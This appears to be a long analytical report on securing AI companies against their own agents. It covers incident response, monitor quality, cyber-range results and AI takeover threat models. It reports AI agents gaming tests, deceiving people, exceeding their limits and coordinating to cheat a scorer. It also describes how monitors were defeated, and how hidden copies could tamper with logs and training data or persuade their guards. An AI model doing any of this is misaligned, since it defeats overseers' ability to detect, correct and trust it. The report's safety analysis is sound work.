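Cloud logs and billing records help the company find the copies it needs to shut down, because every copy uses computing power that somebody pays for. If all the copies depend on a model running on the company's servers, the company can also stop them all by switching off that model, wherever their tools are. This cruder method has no equivalent for human intruders. It also stops everyone else's agents that use the model, and it doesn't stop copies running on stolen weights elsewhere.

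Finally, responders check for what the agent left behind, such as new accounts, altered code or changes to training data. They can rebuild affected machines from clean backups, but to tell which backups are clean, they need to know when the agent began acting without permission. Anthropic's report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The distinction matters here because a company can restore altered code but can't take back weights that have been copied outside its systems. Clean-up may take weeks, and thoroughness matters more than speed once the agents have stopped.

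The delays before that point add up. If monitoring software runs once an hour, an alert waits two hours for a reviewer, the review takes 30 minutes, the decision takes an hour and cancelling credentials takes ten minutes, the agent can act for up to four hours and 40 minutes. Halving the time to cancel credentials would save five minutes, while a second reviewer on duty might save an hour or more.

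### Why an hour matters more against software

In the scenario Redwood Research considered, agents work at 30 times human speed, so one agent does 30 hours of work in an hour. In that hour, a hundred copies would do 3,000 hours of work, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time job. The copies need computing power, so a limit on how much computing each user can start also limits the damage from a slow response.

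Security teams sometimes watch a human intruder for days before acting, to find all the accounts the intruder controls and close them together. Waiting is much riskier with an AI agent if it can do months of work in that time. However, a company can suspend the agent's virtual machine and save its memory, which lets investigators study the agent after stopping it.

Suspending an agent is reversible, so software could reasonably do it without waiting for a person. If a company runs 100,000 agents a day and wrongly suspends one in 1,000 for 20 minutes each, it loses about 33 hours of agent time a day, which is a small loss. Switching off a whole model on the same evidence would interrupt far more work. It therefore makes sense for software to suspend single agents and for people to decide on larger shutdowns, under a deadline like the one OpenAI set for its most serious alerts after the July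 breach.

All of this depends on the monitor noticing the problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which agents worked on an ordinary task and a second task at the same time, while another model tried to detect the second task by reviewing their actions. Accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. This makes a company's newest model harder to monitor, since the company may have no stronger model to use as the monitor.

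Companies generally use their own models as monitors, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026). A misaligned model might therefore not report a copy of itself. A company can test for this by giving the monitor known examples of misbehaviour and checking whether it flags them, but 80,000 Hours says companies weren't yet doing so at scale.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

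### METR's test of means, motive and opportunity

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined how well Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could cope with their own agents between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI.

METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, a test it borrowed from criminal investigation. The table summarises the findings reported in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June.

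| | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Benchmarks, open-ended challenges, the companies' own use of agents | Agents finished projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
| Motive | Reported incidents, cheating in tests, incentives in training | Agents often deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
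| Opportunity | Details of monitoring, an exercise inside Anthropic | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied |

An agent could have a motive for a rogue deployment without wanting power. Companies usually limit the computing resources agents get, and 80,000 Hours points out that an agent could finish more tasks, and get more approval, by taking extra. On one hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. This shows that training can produce agents that break rules to complete their work, although cheating on a test is very different from running hidden copies.

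In an exercise inside Anthropic, the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks acting as a misaligned Claude and defeated the company's monitors with modest effort. METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. A model would have had to do that planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it, so METR thought models of the time would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

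Anthropic's best internal models were also poor at judging attacks on the monitoring system. Rein wrote 32 attack strategies, half of them effective, and the models did little better than chance at telling which ones would work. He estimated that if a deeply misaligned Claude took enough actions to achieve anything meaningful, Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most, and could then find and undo most of what it had done.

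These weaknesses explain why METR thought agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. Agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Some companies protected model weights separately. According to 80,000 Hours, as of May, OpenAI and Anthropic required two people to approve access to the weights, Google planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known protection of this kind.

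These conclusions describe what a company could do once it was looking hard, but they don't show how long it would take to start looking. In July, OpenAI's agents shared a message board for days, and OpenAI has not reported that this set off any alert. METR expected agents to get better at acting without permission within months, so its findings from March are weak evidence about the stronger models that companies were using by December. METR tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

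The companies had considerable control over what the public learned. Until a company approved the release of its private information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. The companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. They had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

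METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR probably had to make these concessions to get access, but they mean that readers can't tell from the report which company had the weakest monitoring.

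### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers models up to July 15, raised the rating to low.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new rating as their best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the company's evidence was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version,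 that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities weakens as models improve. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It also found that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that danger.

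The October review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave it a better basis for its judgement. This time, though, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers had to take more of its judgement on trust.

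### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have this role. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

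An assessor who is already inside could help with incident response as well as yearly reports. An assessor who sees an alert as it arrives can ask why a test is still running, though they can't order anyone to stop it. An investigator who comes later has to reconstruct what staff knew at the time.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges says rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many of METR's staff.

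The criticism of METR's authority seems right, because METR depends on an agreement, whereas a bank supervisor has legal authority. The criticism of its independence is less decisive, since METR published harsh judgements of Anthropic's evidence in October. Close ties might still affect which judgements it publishes, as METR conceded about its report on the four companies.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the July breach, writes in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game it. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure, but can't yet say with much confidence whether the procedure would keep people safe. She therefore wants companies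 to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can argue about what it means.

### If an AI has already spread outside

A company loses most of these options if an AI system copies its weights to other people's computers and runs there. Governments would then have to respond, possibly without knowing what they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acted as senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that identifying who or what was behind the attack was key to shaping the international response. A government that blamed a foreign state by mistake might retaliate against another victim of the attack.

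Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, studies an extreme version of this problem for RAND. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considers three things the United States might do alone and at short notice. He does not cover local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, or ways to deter or persuade the AI.

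The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power grids below. But a strong pulse reaches a fairly small area, and Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would also protect much of the equipment inside them. A windowless metal building weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how much equipment would survive without setting off the weapons.

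The damage to people could easily exceed the damage to the AI. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, humanity would destroy its own power and communications without eliminating the AI. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it can't be done from a single point. Vermeer considers three methods. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic would require control of most of the world's largest network operators, many of them outside the United States. Disabling the directory that matches website names to numerical addresses would mainly affect people, because software can use the addresses directly. Disconnecting physical links would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks.

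Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would remain on their machines, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet. Hospitals, banks, power companies and armies would also lose connections they depend on.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with specialised AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Defenders could run such a program in large data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into.

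The hunter AI would be difficult to control. The restrictions that make it safe might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and without them it could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but it remains highly speculative.

He finds none of the three reliable, even if authorities accept enormous damage, and combining them might also fail. Some escaped AIs might still be stoppable, because his scenario is deliberately severe. He says if authorities knew where the AI was running, cutting power to those data centres or to a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. The need for specialised chips also limits where a full copy could run.

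Such targeted action would still require help from many companies and governments, and Vermeer assumes there would be no time to organise it from scratch. He recommends arranging this help before a crisis, so that countries could carry out many local shutdowns together instead of relying on one country to attempt a global one.

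## What capable AI does for attackers and for defenders

Capable AI reduces the time and skill an attack requires, which weakens every defence that depends on attackers running out of either. It can also do security work that organisations could never afford to pay people to do. Its ability to attack is easier to measure than its ability to defend, because testers can build a practice network, called a cyber range, and see whether a model breaks into it.

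### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company network that follows many standard defensive practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

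Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardest cyber range. The model's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

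Until April, no model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* give the earlier scores, though their figures for GPT-5.5 differ by one.

| Model | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Zero Energy (hardened) |
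|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None | No figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | None | No figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No figure | No figure | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | No figure | No figure | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No figure | No figure | 12 of 12 |

AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

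The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and the results don't show how often they would have succeeded without the extra access.

### What an undefended network can show

A range like this tests whether a model can find a way through a network and complete every step, but not whether somebody would have stopped it. AISI made this point about its April ranges, which had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. A model that can ignore alerts can try things that would quickly expose it in a well-monitored company.

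Many companies are not well monitored, however. In Mandiant's cases from 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, more than 20 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Those intruders were mostly trying to hide, so a noisy AI agent might be noticed sooner, but defenders would have to notice it within hours, including at night and on weekends.

AI models seem to have improved less at evading detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. If that pattern holds in real networks, good detection is more useful against these models than their record on Zero Energy suggests.

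Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a company network that follows good practice can still be much easier to break into than the best-protected systems. "Hardened" therefore covers a wide range of difficulty, and a company guarding model weights should aim for the upper end.

The number of runs is a smaller problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is probably high, because a model with an 80% chance of success would succeed 12 times in a row only about 7% of the time. But all 12 runs were on one network, so they don't show how the model would do on others. Test budgets can also make models look weaker than they are. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process.

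RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's progress in the same system. If an organisation cleans up only partly after one AI intruder, the next may therefore find it easier to attack.

### Attacks on real organisations

Evidence from outside the laboratory is newer and less precise. At the start of November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven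 attacks*).

Those attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI let them work faster, on more targets and for less money. Organisations that had neglected basic precautions lost some of the protection they used to get from attackers' limited time.

AI also increases the number of possible attackers. Schneier distinguishes skill from ability. A person once needed years of training to break into a network, and now may need only a tool. He thinks long training in a dangerous skill usually teaches professional ethics too, which is partly why so few doctors poison people. Someone who gets the ability from a machine skips that training and the ethics usually taught with it.

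Cheaper attacks make it profitable to target people who previously weren't worth attacking, as Manheim predicted. If an attack cost $168 a run and worked as reliably as it did on Zero Energy, a thief could profit from a network worth only a few hundred dollars. Real attacks would cost more, since the thief would also have to get initial access, avoid detection and turn the stolen data into money.

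### Proving that software is safe

AI's most impressive contribution to defence may be in formal verification. Software tests run a program on particular inputs, so a program can pass a million tests and still fail on an input that an attacker finds. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, but writing one used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

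Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Other programs reuse the code in these libraries, so one fix can protect many products. Claude found bugs that people had missed for years, and sometimes had to repair the code before the proof would work.

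The method starts with a precise statement of what the software must never do. The model then writes a proof that the software never does it, and a separate program called a proof checker tests each step. If a step is invalid, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this one of the best uses of language models, because made-up steps can't get past the checker. The checker is small enough for people to verify. Defenders can therefore use a proof from a model they don't trust, provided they choose the statement themselves.

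Some of the project's proofs show that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error. These proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. A larger input could still cause an error, and so could a program that uses the library in a way the test programs don't. The proofs are about the compiled code that the processor runs, so they account for mistakes introduced during compilation, which a proof about the human-readable version could miss.

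A library without memory errors can also give wrong answers, unless someone proves that its answers are right. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of one formally verified cryptographic library, describes how the library gave users incorrect outputs because of a bug in another component it relied on. A buyer who hears that software is "verified" needs to ask which parts the proof covers and what it assumes about the rest.

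Even perfect software would leave other common ways in, such as phishing, stolen passwords and bad settings. AI can help with some of these. AISI used leading models to look for bad settings in its own cloud systems and found several kinds worth correcting. But the methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results, which suggests that a small organisation can't rely on a model alone for its security.

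### More flaws than people can fix

Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed about 91%. Only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the findings.

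By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, or about 12%, had been fixed. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic. Still, many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who now receive far more reports than before. Larger projects cope better. Horne said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

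Suppose an attacker's AI could find 100 flaws in a collection of programs. If defenders find 90 of them and fix 12% of those, about 89 remain. If a better model helped them find 99, they would fix only about one more at the same rate of repair. Fixing half of the original 90 would leave 55. Organisations in this position would probably benefit more from spending money on testing and installing repairs than on a better bug-finder.

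Users then have to install the fixes. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The median time to patch in Verizon's data was 43 days. Reducing exposure is more realistic for many of these organisations, since attackers on the internet can't directly reach a machine that isn't connected to it.

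Old equipment makes this worse, because its maker may no longer issue patches. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An AI reviewer can identify a vulnerable pump controller in minutes, but someone still has to buy a replacement and stop the pump to install it.

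### Security that people are too expensive to provide

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, is more optimistic about what a single well-resourced company could do. In 2024 he argued that people worried about the theft of model weights had overlooked an important fact: a company with AI powerful enough to be worth stealing could also use it for defence. His essay, Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, is mainly about insiders, because most outside attackers start by taking over an insider's account. He proposes four changes:

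- An AI reviews every command before it runs. It blocks the most suspicious ones and alerts another employee, and it marks milder cases for later review.
- An AI takes over tasks that require dangerous privileges. Staff describe what they need in plain English and lose the ability to run the commands themselves.
- An AI writes much finer permissions. Tools for this already exist, but outside the military few people use the strictest ones because they are so tedious to set up.
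- An AI investigates every alert, including the ones human staff would never have time to read.

AI could make it much cheaper to review every command a company's employees run. If 1,000 employees each ran 500 commands a day and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, the company would need about 520 full-time reviewers. An AI that processed 1,500 words per command would cost about $5,000 a day at the price RAND quoted in 2024, half a cent for about 750 words. A company that spends billions on computing might still be able to afford a more capable AI reviewer at several times that cost.

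A skilled insider might write a command whose harmful effect a reviewer misses. Such an effect is harder to hide if staff lose their privileges and instead make plain requests that another system turns into commands. Far fewer people would then have the kind of administrator's access that Snowden had.

Shlegeris is very unsure whether these techniques would radically reduce risk overall. He thinks they could drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data, but he doesn't claim they would make SL5 easy. When he wrote, companies weren't planning to adopt them. Some have since moved in this direction, including OpenAI, with its wider monitoring after July, and Anthropic, with its auto mode for agents.

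### Whether the helpers can be trusted

The argument assumes that the AI helpers aren't trying to undermine the company's security. This matters most for the second change, because an AI administrator that handles everyone's privileged requests has more access than any of the staff it replaces. If it is misaligned, the company has replaced many limited insider threats with one very powerful one. It is safer to rely on an untrustworthy model for proofs, because a checker can reject bad ones, than for judgements that an employee's behaviour looks innocent, which have no comparable check.

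Shlegeris says companies could use the same techniques to monitor untrusted models with trusted ones. This requires a monitor that is both trustworthy and capable enough, which is hardest to find for the newest models. He also suggests testing suspect models with staged opportunities to misbehave, but this has the same limitation as Anthropic's Siren test if the models recognise the staging.

A spy might also trick an honest AI reviewer into approving a command by writing a jailbreak into it. Shlegeris replies that the spy may get only one attempt, because the company can fire anyone it catches. But spies can practise at home on public models, which makes the real attempt less risky if the company's reviewer is a similar model.

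He also suggests hiding any text the suspect wrote from the investigating model. An AI that examines unusual network traffic might need only the times, amounts and destinations, and a spy can't easily put a persuasive message into those. This gives the model less information but makes it harder to manipulate.

### Rebuilding in a hurry

Rapid AI progress may also give companies reasons to replace infrastructure proven over years of use. Redwood Research considers what happens if AI agents rewrite the software that schedules jobs, connects chips or separates users. New chips and network equipment often need new code, and faster code saves money in huge data centres. A company might even rewrite everything for security, fearing that foreign states know of flaws in standard products.

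All this new code would create a large and confusing set of places to attack. The network filter that Anthropic wrote itself failed, which gives this concern some support. If misaligned agents wrote the new infrastructure, they could also leave openings for themselves. One of the worst outcomes Redwood considers is that the agents compromise the data centres so thoroughly that the company can no longer see what is happening inside them.

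Redwood is unsure how strong the pressure to rebuild will be. Most gains in training efficiency probably come from software that security doesn't depend on, and agents could improve that software with less danger. Formal verification might also make some new infrastructure safer than what it replaces, but only if the company waits for the proofs before switching over, and a company rebuilding in a hurry may not wait.

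### Defenders without the best models

Defenders also need permission to use capable AI. Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the leading American models refused. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had required OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

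In response, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that promised to share open tools for defence. Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort to protect open models from regulation. Nvidia conceded in a letter that nobody can control a model's weights after release, so an open model strong enough to help the next company in Hugging Face's position would also be available to attackers.

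Programmes for vetted defenders are a better answer when they work, because they give defenders abilities that most attackers don't have. But an organisation under attack can't spend days proving its identity, so it needs to arrange and test access beforehand, or keep a less capable model on its own computers for emergencies.

### When AI helps one side more

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin (2026) explains Chismon's reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack gives a clear signal of success, such as a working exploit, which suits an automated system that learns by trial and error. Defence often gives no such signal, because a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

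Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack may have almost no consequences for the attacker, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to consider each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and judging others partly by how far their effects reach and whether staff can reverse them. He says autonomous defence isn't yet ready to be relied on, though the NCSC is building an autonomous system to defend government networks and critical infrastructure.

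His argument is weaker where defenders can create clear signals and make errors easy to undo. A proof checker gives a definite result. A company can test a patch on a copy of its system before applying it to the real one, and it can suspend a single agent without much loss. Defenders also know their own networks and can read their own code, while an outside attacker has to explore and may set off an alarm with each step.

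These advantages are greatest for an organisation with modern equipment, good logs, plenty of computing power and early access to the best models. A leading AI company has most of these resources, though it also attracts the strongest attackers and has to monitor its own models. A hospital or water utility has few of them. An AI system that had escaped its developer and was looking for money or computers could choose among millions of such organisations, and would only need to find some that hadn't kept their defences up to date.

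## Whether security would prevent a takeover

Neglected defences at hospitals and water utilities would matter much less if no hostile AI system ever got loose to attack them. The hope that security could ensure this rests on three premises:

1. An AI system can't take over without breaking some barrier, such as a sandbox, an access control or the protection around its weights.
2. Good security can make each such break unlikely, or catch it before it leads to anything worse.
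3. Every developer of a system capable of takeover will have security that good, and will keep it.

If all three premises are true, no AI system takes over. If they are only probably true, the risk of a takeover is at most the sum of the chances that each is false. In a made-up example with a 10% chance of a route around every barrier, a 5% chance that good security fails, and a 30% chance that some developer is careless, the risk is at most 45%. It would probably be much lower, because an AI system with an opening might not try to use it, or might fail later. Halving the 5% lowers the limit by only 2.5 percentage points, so excellent engineering achieves little if the other two premises are weak.

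### Influence without a break-in

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think an AI system could take over without a break-in. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* they imagine a system that is allowed to talk to only one person, who wants it to invent a technology that no human could. She would have to carry out many steps she didn't understand, so the system could in effect act through her. It wouldn't need to persuade her to break a rule, because following its instructions would be her job.

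This argument is strongest for inventions that nobody can check. It is weaker for mathematical proofs, since a proof checker can reject a bad one whatever its source, and much ordinary software falls in between. A company could therefore give its least trusted models only work that is easy to check, and still get a lot of value from them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people lose the safety of a box once they let the system affect the world. That seems too strong, because a developer can give up some usefulness for some safety. However, this trade-off gets worse as systems improve, because people would most want a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) to do the work they couldn't do or check themselves.

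An older version of the debate was about whether an AI could persuade its guard to release it. Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI in a private text chat while someone else played the gatekeeper. In one game, the gatekeeper had to pay $20 if he let the AI out, and Yudkowsky risked nothing. The gatekeeper let him out and paid. Yudkowsky says he used no trick, such as offering the man $21 to give in. He has reported five such games. He won three, and both losses were among the three games with larger stakes. He has never released the transcripts.

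Even if the games were a fair sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a fair sample, because the gatekeepers were volunteers interested in the question, and each sat alone with only money at stake. A trained guard who could call a colleague might do much better, but an AI might also be more persuasive than the human who played it. The games are decent evidence that a determined talker can sometimes change the mind of someone who expected to hold firm, but they don't give a usable estimate of how often a real system would succeed against real staff.

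People may also hand over power without any persuasion. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity through their numbers, even if they weren't superintelligent. He supposes that a developer trains the first system able to do whatever a person can do from a computer. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number equals 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

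In his main scenario, people spread these copies throughout the economy because they are profitable. Some run robots or military drones. The copies mostly behave well until they have a good chance of winning together, as rebels often do before a revolution.

Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems could find a way around the usual proposal for stopping them, which is to switch off their servers, though he accepts that this would make things harder for them. Human allies might rent property and servers for them, or the systems might fake their work records so that a company believed its servers were earning it money.

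Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to defeat humanity and coordinate with each other. The coordination has been easier to believe since July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board that nobody had intended them to have. But their shared interest was in cheating to get a test score, which is very different from planning together to overthrow governments.

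Even if people do hand over this much, a takeover would probably still require an AI system to do something forbidden. An agent that runs a power grid has permission to run it, but not to cut off a city until the mayor obeys. However, there may be nothing that physically prevents it from doing so. Governments require two people to launch a nuclear weapon even though they trust their officers, and they could keep similar limits on what an AI system can do with a grid, an army or a chip factory. Whether an AI system would have to break through a barrier to take over therefore depends partly on whether people keep barriers around the most important powers. Commercial and military pressures mostly work against keeping them, since each extra approval slows the system down.

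### Taking control of the AI company first

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who helped investigate the July breach, thinks a takeover would most likely start inside an AI company. She describes how it could unfold in *Ajeya Cotra*, a long Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the breach.

Agents first take a small share of the company's computing power, enough to run perhaps 100 to 10,000 copies that no human knows about. They interfere with the logs and monitors that might reveal them. New models come out every few weeks, and the hidden agents recruit each one or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them. Meanwhile, staff keep handing research and operations to AI agents, so the hidden group controls more and more of the company. By the time it controls most of the company's work, governments and armies may depend on the company's models.

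Only the early steps of this route require a break-in. After that, the agents benefit from access that people voluntarily give to AI systems, so security would have to stop them at the beginning or soon after. Cotra also doubts that staff would notice the signs. Today's agents are sloppy, so staff might mistake deliberate hiding of evidence for another careless error. The investigators faced this problem because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the July records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but said they couldn't rule them out, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

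In August, Cotra wrote that the July incident felt like it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. She based the comparison on how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how far they went to deceive. She also expected leading agents to be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but that forecast doesn't cover whether a takeover would follow.

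The 50% is an impression of how close agents are to a takeover, not a probability that one will happen. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so nobody knows how far agents would have to go to reach one. The qualities she lists also mostly describe what agents are inclined to do. A group of agents could be halfway to a takeover in its willingness to break rules and still lack most of the skills it would need.

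The best evidence that security would prevent a takeover is that the agents rarely considered what humans might do, as Cotra grants. The ones that took over part of OpenAI's research systems on July 19 were so conspicuous that the company quickly shut them down, and an AI system that easy to notice won't stay hidden inside a company for months.

Cotra replies that this carelessness may have come from how the test was set up. The agents had read that an automated scorer would check their work, so they put enormous effort into fooling it. (OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were worried about, so their first method of cheating would have worked.) She thinks they might have put the same effort into deceiving people if they had read that people would check, since the models understand people well enough to give relationship advice. This is plausible but untested. OpenAI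 has withdrawn the main model, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment with different instructions.

Vivek Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the discussion puts too much weight on the agents' motives. He would keep the records of their actions somewhere the agents couldn't write to, and he asks why nobody was monitoring network traffic in and out of the sandboxes, a precaution any experienced operations engineer would have demanded.

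Haldar is probably right that such measures would have stopped this incident, which supports the premise that security can catch a break-in. But the incident also weakens the premise that every developer will have that security, because one of the world's leading AI companies had left out the basics during a test of hacking ability.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in systems with many closely linked parts, small failures combine in unforeseen ways, so some accidents are normal even when the operators are competent. On that view, Haldar's fixes would help but wouldn't prevent every accident, and each added safeguard would be another part that could fail.

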